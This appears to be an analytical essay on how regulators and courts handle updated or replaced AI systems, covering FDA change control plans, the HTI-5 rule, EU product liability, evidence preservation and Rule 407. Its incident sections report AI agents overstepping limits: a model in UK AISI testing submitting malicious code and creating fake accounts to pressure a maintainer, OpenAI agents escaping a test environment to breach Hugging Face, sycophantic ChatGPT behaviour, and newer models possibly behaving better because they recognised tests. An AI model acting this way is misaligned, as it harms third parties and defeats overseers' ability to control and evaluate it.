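The medical plans are harder to judge. Their tests come before release, so they could stop a bad update from reaching patients. But a company that rejected a version in testing would have no reason to say so publicly, and the two reviews of plans examined how many exist and what they disclose, not whether patients did better. Fibresolve's first update was small and probably harmless, so it showed little about whether its plan could stop a bad one.

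Of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024, 60 had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total, according to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures show that the original review misses faults, but they don't separate faults in the original software from those introduced by an update.

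### A disclosure rule that ends in December 2026

Many predictive tools in hospitals never go through the FDA's device review. Since January 2025, a different federal rule has covered those built into certified health-record software, such as sepsis alerts. It has required developers to manage each tool's risks and to give users 31 pieces of information about it, including what data the tool was trained on, how well it performs, and how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

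On 26 October 2026, the federal office for health information technology finalised a rule, HTI-5, that removes both requirements, effective 28 December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) gives the office's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, compliance was expensive, and the office considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination. The government expects the whole rule, which also drops many older technical requirements, to save $1.55 billion.

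The office is probably right about clinicians, but some of those who objected during the public consultation pointed out that hospital safety and purchasing teams also use the information. A team that knew how a tool performed when the hospital bought it could use that as a baseline to check whether an update had made it worse. Hospitals can still ask for the same details in their contracts, but small ones with little bargaining power may not get them.

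The FDA has not loosened its own rules in the same way. It recently refused a petition to remove the premarket review requirement for software that helps radiologists detect disease. According to the review of radiology devices, this suggests that the agency still prefers change control plans.

### What a general-purpose model lacks

Most AI devices the FDA has authorised make predictions rather than generate text, according to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025). Fibresolve is a typical example, with a fixed intended use. It gives one of two answers about one disease, so two percentages describe most of what a regulator needs to compare.

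A model like GPT-4o has no such limit on its use. Its provider could test an update on medicine, law and programming and still miss a change in how the model treats someone with delusions. There is also no agreed measure of whether a chatbot has improved. OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in a small trial with users. A change control plan would have stopped it only if the plan included a test for flattery.

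Listing the changes in advance is more realistic, at least for routine ones. A provider could specify how it will test a lower numerical precision, a new filter or a move to different hardware, and how large a difference it will accept. Such a plan would cover much of the version drift that outsiders now struggle to detect. It would cover less of the product drift, because a provider can't describe the abilities of a successor it hasn't trained yet. The EU's exception for planned changes has a similar weakness. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan has to be.

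The FDA's method suits a narrow product built on a general-purpose model better than it suits the model itself. A tool that summarises hospital notes has one purpose, and doctors could agree on what counts as a serious error. Its maker could write a plan for moving to a newer model and test each candidate on the same set of notes. But the maker would need a fixed snapshot of the model being tested, and enough notice to finish testing before the model's provider retired the old one.

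The vehicle rules depend less on a fixed purpose. An authority could audit how a provider records, tests and reverses its updates without deciding what the model is for. It could also require a provider to report a serious fault, the affected versions and the date of the fix, as Waymo must. Restricting the product until a fix is ready would be harder. Waymo could stop using freeways and keep driving on city streets, because a freeway is easy to recognise. A provider whose model gives dangerous medical advice can't block medical conversations as easily, because users bring up their health while asking about other things.

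## Who answers for harm done by a version that has since been replaced?

Recalls and change control plans aim to prevent harm, but after an AI system has harmed someone, a court or regulator may have to judge a version that no longer runs. The court or regulator then has to work out what that version did, who controlled it, and whether a later fix is evidence of fault.

### Reconstructing what happened

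Suppose a patient says that a hospital's chatbot recommended a dangerous drug dose to her in March, and the provider has since replaced the model. The saved conversation can show what the chatbot told her. An investigator has to run the old system again to find out why it gave that answer, or whether a stricter filter would have stopped it. The investigator needs the old system's weights, system prompt, filters, settings and any documents the model had searched, and the server logs showing which version handled her conversation.

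The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had many such records when one of its own tests went wrong in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was testing models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

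In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) had Mythos 5 continue from the point in the saved transcript just before it submitted the code, with software standing in for the internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

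To decide causation, courts similarly ask whether the harm would have happened even if the operator had given a clearer warning. In these replays, more information about the maintainer made no difference, but an explicit ban usually worked. An operator would normally put such a ban in the system prompt or the user's instructions, so the experiment is only a rough guide to what a real warning would have done.

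Testing newer models could not have answered that question. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran several models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic could truthfully tell a court that its latest models almost never do this, but that wouldn't show what Mythos 5 was likely to do in July.

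It is also unclear whether the newer models are safer. They suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs, so they may have behaved better because they recognised the test. Results also depend on the scenario. When Anthropic recreated a separate incident from its own testing, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

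Testing the original weights with different filters could be just as misleading. Anthropic's incidents also happened with its cybersecurity filters off, and the company found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An investigator who tested the model with those filters on might have concluded that the attacks could not have happened.

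A company can also use old records to correct its first explanation. In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation. After rerunning the models from points in the saved transcripts, it concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It also found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

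### Keeping evidence and deleting data

In the same month as AISI's incident, experimental OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that an agent had escaped its test environment through a software vulnerability. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all materials "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

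That wording seems broad enough to include the experimental weights and the faulty test environment. Later in August, OpenAI said it would overhaul its research and training systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). To do both, OpenAI would have to save the old environment before repairing it.

In the US, a company generally has to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. If it destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent, a federal court can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to the company. But a provider that updates a model every week may overwrite the relevant version before anyone complains, and routine deletion before the duty to preserve begins usually carries no penalty.

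Preserving conversations can conflict with users' privacy. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing for copyright infringement and wanted evidence that ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. OpenAI, which normally erased deleted chats within 30 days, objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users. Its duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September. Until then, for more than four months, most ChatGPT users could not fully delete a conversation.

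Old weights, prompts and filters are easier to keep than conversation logs, because they mostly don't record what individual users said. A provider could store every released version by default and keep a conversation only when a user reports harm or a court asks for it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years but automatic logs for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law calls for longer. Under EU product liability law, an injured person has three years to sue, so the logs could be deleted before the case starts.

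### Who controlled the version

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2850) applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that its maker was at fault. Software counts as a product even if people use it only over the internet. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, except property or data used only for work.

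A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect comes from an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates itself, or if it authorises or consents to another company's changes. The provider of a hosted model therefore can't easily defend itself by arguing that the defect appeared only after release.

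The rule on missing updates could discourage providers from keeping old snapshots available. If a snapshot has a known dangerous fault, a provider that leaves it open to all customers risks liability for not fixing it. The provider could avoid most of that risk by withdrawing the snapshot from general use but keeping it for investigators and researchers.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, takes on a manufacturer's liability. If the original manufacturer makes the substantial modification, the modified product counts as newly placed on the market, so a 2027 update could bring a 2025 chatbot under the new directive. Where product safety law sets a threshold for "substantial", that threshold applies, so the uncertainties in the AI Act's definition may carry over.

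A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

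These rules would help the patient if the provider refused to hand over the old version of the chatbot. They may help less if the provider no longer had a copy, because the duty covers evidence at the defendant's disposal. Courts will have to decide how to treat a provider that deleted the version before she sued.

The patient could face another obstacle, because the directive doesn't treat information itself as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice about horseradish did not make a newspaper a defective product. A provider might argue that a chatbot's advice is also just information. The patient could reply that the software that produced the advice was defective. That seems the better argument, but no ruling under the new directive has settled the point.

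### A hiring tool whose model changed

Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool from a software company, and the tool uses an alias to call a provider's hosted model. The tool shortlists 31% of men and 30% of women. On 1 November the provider points the alias at a new model, and the tool still shortlists 31% of men but only 22% of women. The tool rejects a woman in December, and she complains.

The Product Liability Directive would probably not help her, because neither discrimination nor purely financial loss counts as damage. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made evidence easier to get in such cases, but withdrew it in 2025. She would have to rely on discrimination law, normally against the employer. In the EU, once she has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. It usually can't avoid liability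 by showing that it didn't know about the new model, since indirect discrimination doesn't require intent.

Her case would depend on dated records. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates is a warning sign. The ratio was 0.97 before the switch and 0.71 after it. If equal numbers applied each month, the ratio for the whole calendar year would be 0.92, so an annual summary would hide the problem. Sorting the employer's decisions by date and comparing them with the provider's changelog would reveal it.

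The employer could then try to recover its costs from the software company, which could try to recover them from the provider. Whether they succeeded would depend largely on their contracts. The public terms that Facchini examined let providers change their models, so a software company that had not negotiated better terms might have to bear the cost. It could have reduced this risk by using a fixed snapshot and testing the replacement before switching.

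American applicants have also sued a tool's maker directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue claims against the software company Workday on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not find that Workday's software had discriminated.

If the same switch caused a medical tool to injure a patient, the new directive would apply more directly. The tool's maker arguably consented to the provider's updates by building on an alias, so the change would be within the maker's control. The model probably counts as a component, which could make its provider liable too. The patient could then claim the full amount from either company and leave them to divide the cost.

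### What a later fix implies

A provider that learns of an injury will probably change the model quickly, and the injured person may cite the change as proof that the old version was defective. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence mostly prevents this. A court can't admit evidence of a later measure that would have made the injury less likely to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect, or the need for a warning. It can admit the evidence for other purposes, such as challenging a witness's testimony or, if the defendant disputes the point, showing who controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible.

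The rule exists mainly to avoid discouraging repairs. A company might hesitate to fix a model if the fix could make it lose a lawsuit. A repair is also weak evidence of fault, because careful people learn from accidents they could not have foreseen. The committee that drafted the rule cited an English judge who, in 1869, rejected the idea that because the world gets wiser as it ages, it must have been foolish before.

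The rule covers only measures taken after an injury, so the exact time of the injury matters when a model is patched often. Suppose the flattering version of ChatGPT had harmed one user on 26 April 2025, before OpenAI changed anything, and another on 28 April, after the new system prompt but before the rollback. The first user could not use either change to prove a defect. The second could use the new prompt, because it preceded the harm, but not the rollback.

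Rule 407 doesn't require the provider to have made the change because of the injury, so an ordinary weekly update that happened to remove the fault could also be inadmissible. The case for excluding it is weaker, since the provider would have released the update anyway. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question don't apply the rule to repairs by someone who isn't a defendant. An applicant suing only the employer might therefore be able to use the model provider's later patch as evidence.

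Several courts have also held that an investigation after an accident isn't a repair. A published account like Anthropic's of its 2025 faults might therefore be admissible even if the fixes it describes are not. Companies may publish less as a result. The rule limits only what a court can admit at trial, so the other side can usually still obtain patch records while preparing its case.

California's state courts have their own version of the rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court declined to apply it to strict liability claims over defective products. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not leave a defect in place, and risk many more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of a repair out of one trial. This reasoning applies at least as well to a model with millions of users. Under the EU directive's narrower protection, releasing a better version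 or an update can't by itself make the earlier product defective.

### Conduct the company has already corrected

Regulators can act on conduct that a company has already stopped. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in December 2023 that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had ended the programme in 2020. The settlement still banned it from using such surveillance for five years and required it to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. Deleting an algorithm protects the people whose data went into it but can destroy evidence that other claimants need, unless the company is allowed to keep a copy for their cases.

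The FTC has also asked AI companies about faults they had already fixed. In July 2023 it asked OpenAI about a bug that had shown some ChatGPT users other people's data that March, according to a demand published by The Washington Post. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean the FTC has found that either company broke the law.

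A company's changes can still improve its standing with a regulator. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by what OpenAI had done after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the company over the Hugging Face attack.

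California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored or missed earlier warning signs. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The court has not ruled on these allegations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests better, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a spokesperson said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

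Fixing the test environment wouldn't cancel the remedies Bonta seeks for past conduct. The state is asking for the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but they could be far higher if it counted every person OpenAI had misled.

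Bonta also wants a court order to make OpenAI change its practices, and the fixes matter more to that request. California courts can refuse an injunction if the conduct has stopped and is unlikely to recur. OpenAI therefore has a reason to present its fixes as evidence, and the rules on later fixes don't prevent it from doing so. Bonta alleges that the threat is continuing, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint puts the number of publicly disclosed incidents at 27. The court would need to know what happened in the others to judge whether the fixes are enough, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI has refused to provide those details.
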